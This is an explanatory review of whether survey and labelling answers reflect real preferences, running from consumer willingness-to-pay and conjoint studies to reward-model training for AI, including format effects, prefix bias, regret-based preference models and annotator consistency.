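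How accurate a survey appears also depends on the measure used. Several health studies report sensitivity, the share of people who took a treatment whose choice the survey predicted correctly. A model that predicts everyone will accept a vaccine has a sensitivity of 100%, even though it is wrong about everyone who refuses. Health surveys have been better at predicting who accepts than who declines, as expected if people overstate their willingness to accept.

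For most goods, people say they would pay more than they really do. Much of the evidence comes from contingent valuation, in which researchers ask people directly what they would pay. Haghani and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which hypothetical amounts are 1.2 to 3.13 times the real ones. In a review of such studies, Kanya (2019) found that the ratio of hypothetical to real amounts had a simple average of 3.2, but a pooled estimate of 1.79 for comparisons of mean payments. Individual ratios ranged from 0.7 to 11.8, so no standard discount would reliably correct the hypothetical amounts.

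The meta-analysis with the lowest factor, by Schmidt and Bijmolt, covers 115 estimates from 47 papers. According to the Marketing Center's *Quick but not dirty*, indirect methods overestimated what people would pay by 10 percentage points more than direct questions did. Many researchers had expected conjoint analysis, an indirect method, to do better because it infers what people would pay from their choices among products. Other meta-analyses that Haghani and colleagues cite favour the choice format, so the comparison remains unsettled.

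In transport, the bias often goes the other way. Brownstone and colleagues studied a San Diego motorway where drivers could pay a toll for a faster trip. The drivers' real choices implied that they valued their time much more highly than they did in surveys. Krčál and colleagues found the same pattern in a laboratory, where the real and hypothetical versions of a task differed only in whether people actually had to wait and received real money. The value people placed on avoiding a wait in the hypothetical version was 70% of the value in the real one.

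People calmly filling in a survey may find it hard to imagine how much they will want to escape a traffic jam. Kang and Camerer's experiment fits this explanation, since people paid more to avoid eating unpleasant food when the threat was real. Some drivers may also choose the free route in a survey as a protest against tolls.

### Do relative values transfer?

Researchers who defend using survey choices to predict purchases generally accept that surveys exaggerate how much people will buy. They argue that the relative values people place on a product's features still carry over to the market, so analysts need to correct only the scale and the appeal of buying nothing. Critics reply that people decide differently when the choice is real, so the relative values change too.

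A steak shows what is at stake. Suppose that in a survey, having any steak at all adds 3.0 points of utility, premium quality adds another 0.8, and each dollar of the price subtracts 0.2. Premium quality is therefore worth $4 (0.8 / 0.2), and the most that a typical respondent would pay for a premium steak is $19 (3.8 / 0.2). The table compares the survey with three possible versions of a real shop, where the steak costs $10 and the only alternative is to buy nothing:

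| Setting | Value of premium quality | Most they would pay | Probability of buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $4.00 | $19.00 | 86% |
| Shop: a steak adds only 2.0 points | $4.00 | $14.00 | 69% |
| Shop: the same, with the scale halved | $4.00 | $14.00 | 60% |
| Shop: a steak adds 2.0 points and premium quality only 0.3 | $1.50 | $11.50 | 57% |

Correcting the opt-out fixes the forecast in the second row, and also correcting the scale fixes it in the third. Neither correction would work in the fourth row, where the survey overstated the value of quality relative to money. But the shop sells almost the same number of premium steaks in the last two rows, so a firm couldn't tell from those sales alone which of the two cases it faced.

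An experiment on steak supports the defenders of survey choices. Haghani and colleagues report that Lusk and Schroeder found that hypothetical choices greatly overstated how often people would buy a ribeye steak, but detected no significant bias in how much more they would pay for better features. Alfnes and colleagues found the same for salmon. In a study of donations to restore land after wildfires, people agreed to pay three times as often when the payment was hypothetical. A study of doctors who prescribed medicines for alcoholism suggested that their survey choices and real prescriptions had the same partworths (the values placed on each feature), apart from scale. The Dutch rail and car data suggest the same.

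The transport results are much harder for the defenders to explain. The value of time is a ratio, the utility of a saved minute divided by the utility of a dollar, so the scale cancels out. The appeal of buying nothing cannot account for Krčál and colleagues' 70% either, because the ratio describes how people trade time against money. In that experiment, the relative value of time and money changed when the consequences became real. But Carson and colleagues cite an Australian transport study in which survey and real choices gave statistically equivalent values of time.

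Food experiments can also show changes in relative weights. When Aoki and colleagues told people about additives, information about taste had more influence if people had to buy and eat the food, and information about health risks had more influence if the choice was hypothetical. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter found that people overstated the relative value of contributing to a wildlife campaign but not of a voucher for themselves, perhaps because a hypothetical donation lets people feel generous without spending money. The smartwatch survey with pictures and incentives also seems to have shifted weight from price to the choice of band.

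These results support the defenders for ordinary private goods whose features people can easily judge, but much less so when the choice involves discomfort, delay or moral approval.

### What a short list of features leaves out

A conjoint survey shows people only some of the features that they would consider in real life. Fu and Li (2025), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, model what this does to the estimates. In their model, each feature has a weight and the weights add up to 1. If the survey leaves some features out, people spread the missing weight over the rest. Each effect is then too large by a factor of

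1 / (total real-world weight of the features in the survey)

If the listed features carry 40% of the weight in real life, every effect in the survey is 2.5 times too large.

That version of the model supports the defenders' view, because all the effects grow by the same factor and their relative values stay the same. Fu and Li then add salience, the tendency to give extra weight to whichever feature differs most noticeably between the options. Changing one feature can now alter the weights of the others, and effects can change their order of importance or even their sign, which no single scale factor would correct.

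To test the model, they varied the number of features. In an experiment on political candidates with 1,200 American respondents, the estimated effect of gender fell from 0.15 with two features to 0.03 with six and −0.08 with eight. In another survey of 1,200 people, they allowed only small differences between the candidates. The effect stayed positive but didn't shrink steadily, going from 0.45 with two features to 0.10 with eight and 0.27 with ten. These results fit the prediction about signs better than the one about size.

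Fu and Li also reanalysed a hotel room survey whose versions listed between 4 and 22 features. Internet access was the most important feature in every version, and the effects of the view and towels were also stable. The effects of the pillows, closet and bar varied between versions, although many of these estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A firm could therefore probably trust such a survey about the features that matter most, but should be wary of its ranking of the minor ones.

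None of these experiments observed a real hotel booking or a real vote. They show that relative values can depend on the length of the list, but not which length comes closest to real choices. Fu and Li cite a Brazilian study in which voters punished corruption in a survey but did nothing when they received the same information about their own mayor. But they also cite Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, who found that survey effects closely matched behaviour in a natural experiment. Fu and Li attribute the match to a survey that listed nearly the same features that people considered in real life.

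### Consistent in an experiment, inconsistent in a shop

Correcting the scale for each person would be easier if each person were equally consistent in every setting. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested whether this is so with 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. The customers made 22 decisions about dividing tokens between two accounts, knowing that only one account, chosen by chance, would pay out. The researchers compared these decisions with the customers' purchases of meat and vegetables over 24 months.

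Someone who buys basket A when basket B is cheaper has shown a preference for A. Buying B later, when A is cheaper, contradicts that preference. Chen and colleagues scored each person by how much the person's budgets would have to shrink to remove all such contradictions. The average scores were almost identical, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but individuals' scores in the two settings were not significantly correlated.

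One reason is that the supermarket scores were unreliable. Scores for the same foods in different two-year periods had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.19. With a reliability of about 0.15, even a perfect measure of consistency could correlate with the supermarket scores at only about 0.39 (the square root of the reliability). That leaves room for a detectable correlation, but Chen and colleagues didn't find one.

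The two settings also involved different decisions, one about risk and the other about food. In a second experiment with 302 other customers, scores on the risk and food tasks had a correlation of 0.31, so the subject of the decision doesn't seem to explain everything. But most of these customers shopped too rarely to get a supermarket score, so the study never compared people's experimental food choices with their own food purchases.

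The study didn't estimate partworths, so it can't show whether relative values transfer from surveys to real purchases. But it does give some evidence against assuming that the people who answer most consistently in a survey will also be the most predictable shoppers. An analyst who adjusts scale probably needs market data to do it.

### Evidence that could settle the debate

A fair test would apply only the two corrections that the defenders propose. Researchers could use half of a set of real purchases to estimate one scale factor and one adjustment for buying nothing, and then predict the other half. They would compare those predictions with ones from a model that re-estimates every partworth from the first half. The defenders would have a strong case if, with plenty of data, the corrected survey predicted as well as the re-estimated model across many products. The critics would have a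 strong case if the re-estimated model predicted clearly better and the same features gained or lost weight each time real purchases replaced survey choices.

Brain scans and eye tracking alone can't establish how well survey choices predict real purchases. Kang and colleagues found that hypothetical and real purchase decisions activated common areas of the brain, with stronger activity for real ones. Survey choices could still predict purchases well or poorly given that result, since people might think harder about a real purchase and still give its features the same relative weight.

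Researchers often can't use ordinary sales data for the test either, because prices and features vary too little or move together. If every premium steak costs $4 more than a standard one, researchers can't tell from sales what people would pay for quality alone. Binding choices at randomly assigned prices would solve that problem, but only for products that researchers can deliver.

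## Can a reward model score well by learning the labelling format?

Marketing researchers can check survey answers against purchases, but reward-model developers usually test a model on more answers to the same kind of question it was trained on. They may therefore count it as a success when the model predicts a habit that the question's format produces. For example, a model trained on side-by-side comparisons could learn what stands out when two responses are next to each other. Developers could check for this by collecting judgements of the same responses in two formats and testing whether a model trained on one format predicts judgements in the other equally well.

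### The same responses, rated and compared

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports the clearest test of this kind, though on language models that are now long out of date. Thirteen crowdworkers rated 1,000 responses from 1 to 7, one at a time. Thirteen others saw the same responses in 500 pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's answers on each item and turned the ratings into comparisons, so that a response rated 5 beats one rated 4. They also had GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, do both tasks on a much larger scale.

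The two formats disagreed on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5. (The paper's introduction swaps these figures, but its tables are clear.) Ties account for most of the disagreement:

| Result for a pair | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same response ahead in both formats | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite responses ahead | 14.2% | 8.9% |

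A seven-point scale produces ties easily, since someone who slightly prefers one of two good answers may still give both a 6. Among the human pairs with a winner in both formats, the two formats gave different winners in 34% (14.2 out of 41.5). GPT-3.5's instructions for the comparisons didn't allow ties, but Bansal and colleagues asked it about each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its answer changed, which happened for 47.1% of pairs.

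Even the 34% includes disagreement between people as well as any effect of format, because different people did the two tasks. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth person's comparisons against the majority of the other three, and the two matched 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one was a tie. Scored the same way, the ratings and the comparisons match 63.1% of the time (40.6% plus half of 45.0%). The combined answers of three people should be steadier than one person's, so two groups of three using the same format would probably agree more than 62.7% of the time. But the study had no such groups, and much of the apparent effect of format could be ordinary disagreement between people.

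*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a data set in which the same annotators rated two responses to a prompt, including for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and then chose the better one and indicated how much better it was. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) reports that, in 6,667 of these pairs, the preferred response had the higher helpfulness rating in 5,494, the same rating in 1,052 and the lower rating in 121. Excluding ties, the ratings and choices conflict in only about 2% of pairs.

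That figure probably understates the effect, because annotators saw both responses while rating and may have wanted their choice to match the ratings they had just given. Wang and colleagues also removed pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear overall preference. A change of format would probably reverse between 2% and 34% of clear judgements.

### Training in one format and testing in the other

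Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5 because they had too few human ones. For each of 553 new instructions, a small language model, Alpaca-7B, generated 64 responses, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. People judged these picks against responses from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, using both ratings and comparisons.

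When people compared responses directly, randomly chosen Alpaca responses won 33.9% of the time. Responses chosen by the rating-trained model won 39.2%, a gain of 5.3 points, and those chosen by the comparison-trained model won 45.1%, a gain of 11.2. When people rated responses one at a time, the gains were 5.0 points for the rating-trained model and 4.3 for the comparison-trained one. A developer who tested only with comparisons would have thought the comparison-trained model about twice as useful, even though the two were almost equal when tested with ratings.

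With 553 instructions, the margin of error on the difference between two win rates is up to about 6 points. The comparison-trained model's advantage in its own format is therefore borderline, and its small deficit in the other format could easily be chance. But three further experiments, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, produced the same pattern:

| Experiment | Judge | Comparison-trained model's lead, judged by comparisons | Its lead, judged by ratings |
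|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | People | +5.9 points | −0.7 |
| Smaller reward models | GPT-3.5 | +3.4 | −5.7 |
| Smaller reward models, same loss function | GPT-3.5 | +2.3 | −4.0 |
| Alpaca retrained on the picks | GPT-3.5 | +1.3 | −1.0 |

The pattern persisted when the rating-trained and comparison-trained models both learned to predict winners with the same loss function. Normally the rating-trained model learns to predict a score instead, so this experiment rules out the difference in training method as the explanation and suggests that the pattern comes from the labels.

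GPT-3.5 provided both the labels and the judgments in the last three rows, so its tendencies in each format could have produced the match. That doesn't explain the result of the main experiment, where the judges were people who shared only the format and written guidelines with GPT-3.5. The human result is therefore more interesting, but it also most needs repeating with a larger sample and human training labels.

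Wang and colleagues compared the formats on a much larger reward model, with 70 billion parameters. It scored 93.0 on RewardBench when they trained it on helpfulness ratings, and at best 92.7 when they trained it only on comparisons. The gap is smaller than the margin of error of about one point. RewardBench uses one fixed set of right answers, so this result suggests that neither format is much worse in general, but it can't show whether each model does better when tested in its own format.

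### Fitting the choices with the wrong reward

A reward model also relies on an assumption about how people get from what they value to a choice. When people compare sequences of actions, such as two routes in a driving game, developers usually assume that they prefer the sequence with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people go by regret instead, meaning how far the decisions fell short of the best available ones. When actions have predictable results,

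regret = best total from the start − (reward collected + best total from where the path ends)

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, illustrate the difference with a delivery game. The vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and gets 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose it starts ten moves away, so the best possible total is 40:

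| Path of three moves | Reward collected | Best total from its end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the destination, past two coins | −1 | 37 | 4 |
| Towards the destination, no coins | −3 | 43 | 0 |

The first path has the larger sum and the second has less regret. Suppose people choose the second, but the developer's model assumes they add up rewards. Both paths have three moves, so the model can fit the choice only by giving coins a negative value. It will then correctly predict held-out choices of the same kind. But if two equally short routes lead to the destination and only one has a coin, a vehicle trained on this reward will take the route without the coin, which is the opposite of what people want.

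According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, Knox's team found that regret explained people's choices better than summed reward, and that reward functions learned by assuming people choose based on regret were closer to the true one. The distinction matters less for ordinary chat data, because a reward model usually treats a whole response as a single step. It could matter much more for AI agents, which work in many steps.

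### A different question produces different labels

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the model fixed and tried to change people's choices to fit it. They first taught everyone the point values in the delivery game, so that the rewards stayed the same while the interface varied.

The mildest change was to the wording of the question. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about immediate outcomes moved choices significantly towards summed reward. The question about decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge by regret. Each group had only nine people, and the significance tests compared individual choices, so a few unusual participants could have strongly influenced the results.

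In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each path actually led, including good or bad luck. The question instead significantly shifted choices towards regret, which ignores luck. Stronger interventions worked more reliably. Displaying each path's summed reward or regret, or teaching people to calculate it, clearly moved their choices towards the corresponding rule. But teaching people to calculate regret had no detectable effect on their choices in an unfamiliar game.

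Better label prediction does not always come with a better reward function. After people had learned to add up rewards, the summed-reward model predicted their choices better than it predicted an untrained group's, but the reward functions learned from their choices led to good driving less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits of what such choices can reveal about the reward function. For example, when both paths have three moves, adding 2 points to the reward for every move does not change which path has the higher total, but it could make endless driving more rewarding than reaching the destination.

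Developers who collect labels for chat responses must decide whether to let annotators call two responses equal. Bansal and colleagues allowed this but asked annotators to do it sparingly. Wang and colleagues left out the option because they wanted annotators to look harder for small differences. Their annotators also preferred the second response more often than the first, by 41.6% to 36.5%, although the second responses may have been better. A reward model that scores each response separately can't learn a preference for the second response, because its input doesn't include the order, but it can learn a preference for anything in the text itself.

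### Shortcuts that a random split misses

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on comments from a Reddit legal advice forum, where the comment with more upvotes counted as preferred. The model chose the preferred comment in 79% of held-out pairs. They then paired each comment with a copy that began "I am a woman." The model scored the copy higher 98.8% of the time.

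That percentage says little about the size of the bias. The comments were otherwise identical, so even a tiny bonus for the extra sentence would win nearly every time. Accuracy on pairs of different comments is more informative:

| Where the researchers added "I am a woman." | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither comment | 79% |
| Only the preferred comment | 88% |
| Only the other comment | 61% |

A sentence irrelevant to the legal advice can change many of the model's choices. On a forum about human resources, accuracy fell to 47%, slightly worse than guessing, when the preferred comment began "I am a man." and the other began "I am a woman."

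The bias seems to come mainly from the preference data. Before training, the underlying language models differed in which prefixes they favoured, but after training on the Reddit data they favoured similar ones. Models trained on machine-written responses from the AI company Anthropic generally favoured responses with no prefix. Kumar and colleagues greatly reduced the bias's effect on accuracy by adding copies of the training pairs with random prefixes, and accuracy on the original pairs hardly changed. An ordinary holdout test would therefore have given almost the same score to a reward model with a strong prefix bias and one with a much weaker bias.

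If longer responses tend to win in a data set, a reward model can score well on a random split by favouring length, just as it can by recognising which language model wrote a response. Bansal and colleagues found no such tendency in their data, where preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words. But they had capped the length of every response, and they cite other work in which AI judges favoured lists padded with paraphrases of earlier points.

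*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that response length had a smaller effect than other features when the researchers added them to a reward model. The original model could already infer length from the text, so this result doesn't show that length had no effect on its scores. A more direct test would be to pad a response without adding information and check whether its score rises, much as Kumar and colleagues did with prefixes. The same method could test the effect of style, such as headings or a confident tone.

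A reward model might also favour text from the language model it was built on. Malik and colleagues cite *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which found this bias in language models used as judges. Reward models would need a separate test. On a benchmark with responses from 20 language models, the effect would probably be small, because most comparisons wouldn't involve the base model. But if a developer used the reward model to compare that base model with a rival, any such bias would affect every comparison.

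### Does the reward model need the prompt?

A simple test is to hide the prompt and see how many choices the reward model still predicts. If its accuracy barely falls, it may have learned what preferred responses generally look like but little about which response suits a particular request.

In a related test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each response under its own prompt and under four randomly chosen ones. Two Skywork reward models gave the response its highest score under its own prompt 98 to 99% of the time, against 20% by chance, so these models clearly use the prompt. However, both responses in a preference pair are usually relevant to the request, so a reward model could penalise irrelevant text heavily and still choose between them by their style.

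The researchers also replaced every prompt with a generic instruction such as "Please respond." With the real prompts, the six main reward models' average scores for each prompt correlated with the average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. With the generic instruction, the correlations fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The reward models therefore needed the prompt to identify which requests had received good responses overall, which is a different task from choosing between two responses to the same request.

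*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) describes tests in which researchers truncated maths questions, paired solutions with the wrong questions or changed the numbers. Such tests can show how much a reward model relies on the question when it checks a solution, but checking a solution differs from predicting a preference. Developers could use data they already have to measure how accurately a reward model predicts human choices with the prompt hidden, but published figures are hard to find.

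A high score with the prompt hidden wouldn't prove that a model relies on shortcuts. Suppose its accuracy is 72% with the prompt and 66% without. Some of the 66% may come from length or tone, but some will come from faults visible without the question, such as broken sentences or contradictions. Responses also often reveal much of the question. Changing one feature of the responses at a time would help separate these explanations.

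### When a format effect is information

A defender of the current practice could reply that a difference between formats isn't necessarily an error, because people may attend to different qualities when they rate than when they compare, and care about all of them.

Some of the explanations that Bansal and colleagues collected fit this view. One task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, subject to a long list of rules. People who rated the responses separately gave one a 2 out of 7 because it broke so many rules, and gave the other a 4. In the direct comparison, two of three people preferred the low-rated response, and one of them called the alternative "kind of boring". Seeing the two together seems to have drawn attention to which was more interesting. But in an example from the paper's abstract, comparisons favoured accuracy instead, so a few such cases can't establish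 which qualities each format brings out.

There is better evidence that the formats measure quality at different levels of detail. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) argue that ratings are good for sorting items roughly, and comparisons for separating close contenders. In their simulations, a method that chooses between the two formats as it goes beat existing methods. Wang and colleagues also got a slightly higher RewardBench score, 93.7, by training on ratings and then comparisons than by training on either format alone.

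Ratings also contain something that comparisons leave out. As the logit formula implies, comparisons within a prompt can't show whether both responses were excellent or both were dreadful. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much this matters by training two versions of a reward model on the same human ratings. One version learned each prompt's average rating as well as the differences between its responses, and the other learned only the differences. They then used each version to select the best 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts:

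| Version with 1.7 billion parameters | Pairwise accuracy within a prompt | Average rating of the responses it selected |
|---|---|---|
| Learned averages and differences | 75.3% | 0.12 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| Learned differences only | 76.1% | Baseline |

A developer who chose by pairwise accuracy would pick the version that was worse at selecting responses across prompts. The extra information in the ratings is useful here, so removing it as a format effect would be a mistake.

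The prefix bias is much harder to defend this way, because "I am a woman." doesn't make legal advice any better. Bansal and colleagues' comparison-trained model may have learned qualities that people notice only when they see an alternative but would still value in a single response, or it may have learned features that win comparisons and do nothing for a user who sees one answer. Their data can't distinguish these possibilities, because every judgement came from one of the two formats and none came from people who needed the answer.

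## Do annotators have stable preferences for a reward model to recover?

An annotator who has to rate a reply to "Hello" will give it a score even if they don't care how an AI system returns a greeting. The developer then trains a reward model on that score as if it reflected a preference. If many labels are like this, a reward model could predict held-out labels well but learn little about what people want.

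Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI researchers have worked hard on how to combine labels but have hardly checked whether the labels record preferences.

### How an answer can fail to be a preference

Developers who train on human labels assume that people have preferences between responses, that the labelling task captures them, and that combining many labels recovers them. Many researchers already doubt that combining labels works when people's values differ. Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two assumptions.

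People answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were close to random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People also form preferences as they answer, from whatever the question brings to mind. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that someone may choose one gamble over another and still put a higher value on the one they rejected. People also read the same question differently. For example, one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, and another to mean emotionally supportive.

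It follows that a reward model can predict labels accurately while partly predicting moods, wording and misunderstandings. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many labels do record real preferences, especially when one response is clearly better. They worry mainly about contested subjects such as harm and politics, so the dispute is largely about how common the problem is there. They sort answers into four types:

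| Type of answer | How to detect it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference | Ask the same question again later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person builds one from whatever stands out | Ask an equivalent question in different words | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the person misread the task or didn't pay attention | Change the order of the options, and look for illogical ratings | Fix the task or screen annotators |
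| Genuine preference | Check that the answer survives all these changes and fits the person's related answers | Train on it |

Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass all of these tests, so researchers need interviews or statistical comparisons between groups to find such differences. The tests also don't separate the types cleanly, since a person may change an answer because they have no preference or because they have built a new one. Ghafouri and colleagues decide between the two by judging for themselves whether the content gives anyone a plausible reason to care.

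### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

They first looked for repeated ratings in PRISM, whose participants rated responses in their own conversations. Participants used a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to them (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*).

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same response, from the same model and to the same message, differed by at least 15 points. One person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts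 and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

The 57% share of non-attitudes comes from cases selected for inconsistency, so it doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. Some of these cases may also not be retests. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM participants rated two responses the same model had generated with some randomness. For a message such as "Thank you", the two could easily be identical. A participant who gave one copy 100 and the other 50 may have thought the task required a winner.

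The overall rate of inconsistency is also hard to interpret. It is 19.9% of 683 pairs of PRISM ratings in the main results, but 54.9% of 43,933 pairs in a later check with the same similarity threshold. In a stricter version of that check, 26,582 pairs had identical prompts. Participants sent only 27,172 messages, so most of those pairs are almost certainly ratings of different responses to one message, and people who have preferences should score those responses differently.

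The evidence on wording is better. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. But the average rating was also lower for the second prompt, at 64.7 compared with 79.6. The second prompt mentions maximising "power output", which some people may reasonably have found less alarming. For two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

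### Who goes when inconsistent annotators go

To measure each annotator's consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within a theme / variance expected if the same number of that person's ratings were drawn at random

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings within the theme vary as much as their ratings in general. Most annotators averaged below 1.

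Nobody answers the same question twice in this measure, so it can count careful reading as inconsistency. Suppose a theme contains two harmless prompts and three dangerous ones. One annotator judges by topic and rates all five at 90. Another reads each request and rates the harmless ones at 10 and the dangerous ones at 90. The second annotator's ratings vary more within the theme, so that annotator will probably look less consistent, even if they would repeat every rating exactly. They will also look more permissive, with an average rating of 58 instead of 90.

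The less consistent half of annotators gave average harm ratings 13.19 points lower than the more consistent half. The paper's abstract describes this gap as the shift in the mean from filtering out inconsistent annotators. But if the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half raises the overall mean by only half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. In their simulation, they drew five annotators at a time and took the majority label. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so removing the less consistent half flipped about 11% of labels. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts. Removing a random half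 would also flip some labels, but they don't compare that with removing the less consistent half.

Filtering would change the mix of opinions, because the annotators it removes are on average more permissive. This removes error if their ratings are careless, but if they are the careful readers in the example above, it makes the harm standard stricter by excluding people who disagree with it. The demographic mix probably wouldn't change much, because gender, race, age, income, education and politics explained hardly any of the differences in consistency, although with 97 annotators the analysis could have missed small effects. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

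### The same comparison, three days later

A direct retest shows people the same two responses again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one from a study of whether users like AI responses that draw on personal information. Participants saw two answers to one of their own past questions, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Ten people returned after three days and judged the same pairs, with their earlier choices hidden:

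| First answer | Same response preferred again | Agreement | Range for attainable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 74–85% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 59–71% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 68–80% |

The last column applies the limits derived earlier for predicting the same person's next answer. These limits are rough here because the scale also allowed "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as disagreement.

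This retest is too small to establish that people repeat strong preferences more often, though it makes sense that they would. Agreement differed by 15 points between strong and weaker preferences, with a margin of error of about 22 points even if all 75 comparisons were independent, which they may not be, since they came from only ten people. The retest also had a larger share of strong preferences than the full data set. With the full data set's mix, overall agreement would be about 65%.

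The study's reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, which *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes as approaching the 73.9% retest agreement. But a model that knew each person's preferences could predict as many as 85%, so retest agreement isn't the upper limit. The limit for this model is probably lower than 85%, because it had no training data on the people whose choices it predicted.

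Larger retests of the same response pairs are hard to find, but Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran a much more thorough retest of moral choices in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. In their second study, 82 people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session included the same six pairs of patients twice, with the patients' positions and the order of their features varied. People made their usual choice more than 99% of the time on three easy cases and 86 to 88% of the time on three controversial ones. They were also less stable on cases they found difficult. If everyone were equally consistent, a rate of 86% would mean that two answers from the same person match about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²).

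*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest follow-up of people who had rated AI responses. It brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years but didn't repeat the old comparisons. Participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But endorsing an old statement is easier than making the same choice again, and 46.8% edited theirs when given the chance. In the new conversations, participants' highest-rated model was also the one they ranked first in 68.8% of trials, even though they gave both answers in the same session.

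*PRISM-X* offers indirect evidence that some of the preferences behind the 2023 ratings lasted. The researchers had trained one language model on everyone's 2023 ratings and another that was also tailored to each participant's own. When participants chose among first responses from four models, they picked the tailored model's 31.8% of the time, the shared model's 28.5% and the original model's 22.0%. Training on ratings that reflected no preferences is unlikely to have produced that lead, although part of it arose because the trained models wrote longer responses, which participants favoured. The difference between the tailored and shared models was only borderline significant, so most of the lasting preferences seem to be common to many people.

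Individual labels look less reliable in an experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been switched. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses and explain why. On four trials each, the explanation page presented the rejected response as their choice. People failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected one as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

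Wu didn't ask people to make the original choices again, so they might have chosen the same way a second time. The page also showed only one response, and some people may have noticed the swap without objecting. But the result suggests that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a firm preference.

### What an unstable answer can still reveal

Random utility theory assumes that answers vary, which provides a reply to Ghafouri and colleagues. If an annotator picks A over B 75% of the time, the logit formula gives a utility difference of 1.1. The preference is weak but real, and a reward model can learn it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences that reflect considerations people care about, but not for answers that reflect no preference or are driven by wording and order.

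The reply covers more than they allow. Suppose people with a preference pick A 80% of the time, and 40% of all labels come from people choosing at random. A then wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68% of comparisons. The utility difference shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still has the higher utility. Wu found a similar effect by reversing some training labels at random. Reversing 10% lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected responses halved when 16% of labels were wrong, while a larger model's gap halved at 33%. Random answers therefore mostly shrink the differences between scores, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure.

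Random choices by annotators may distort a reward model more on some topics than on others. If annotators choose at random more often on politics than on cooking, the model will learn smaller score differences for politics, as if quality mattered less there.

The reply is weaker when the same percentage can come from quite different people. In each case below, A wins 60% of comparisons when it appears first, and a reward model that pools everyone learns the same utility difference, 0.41:

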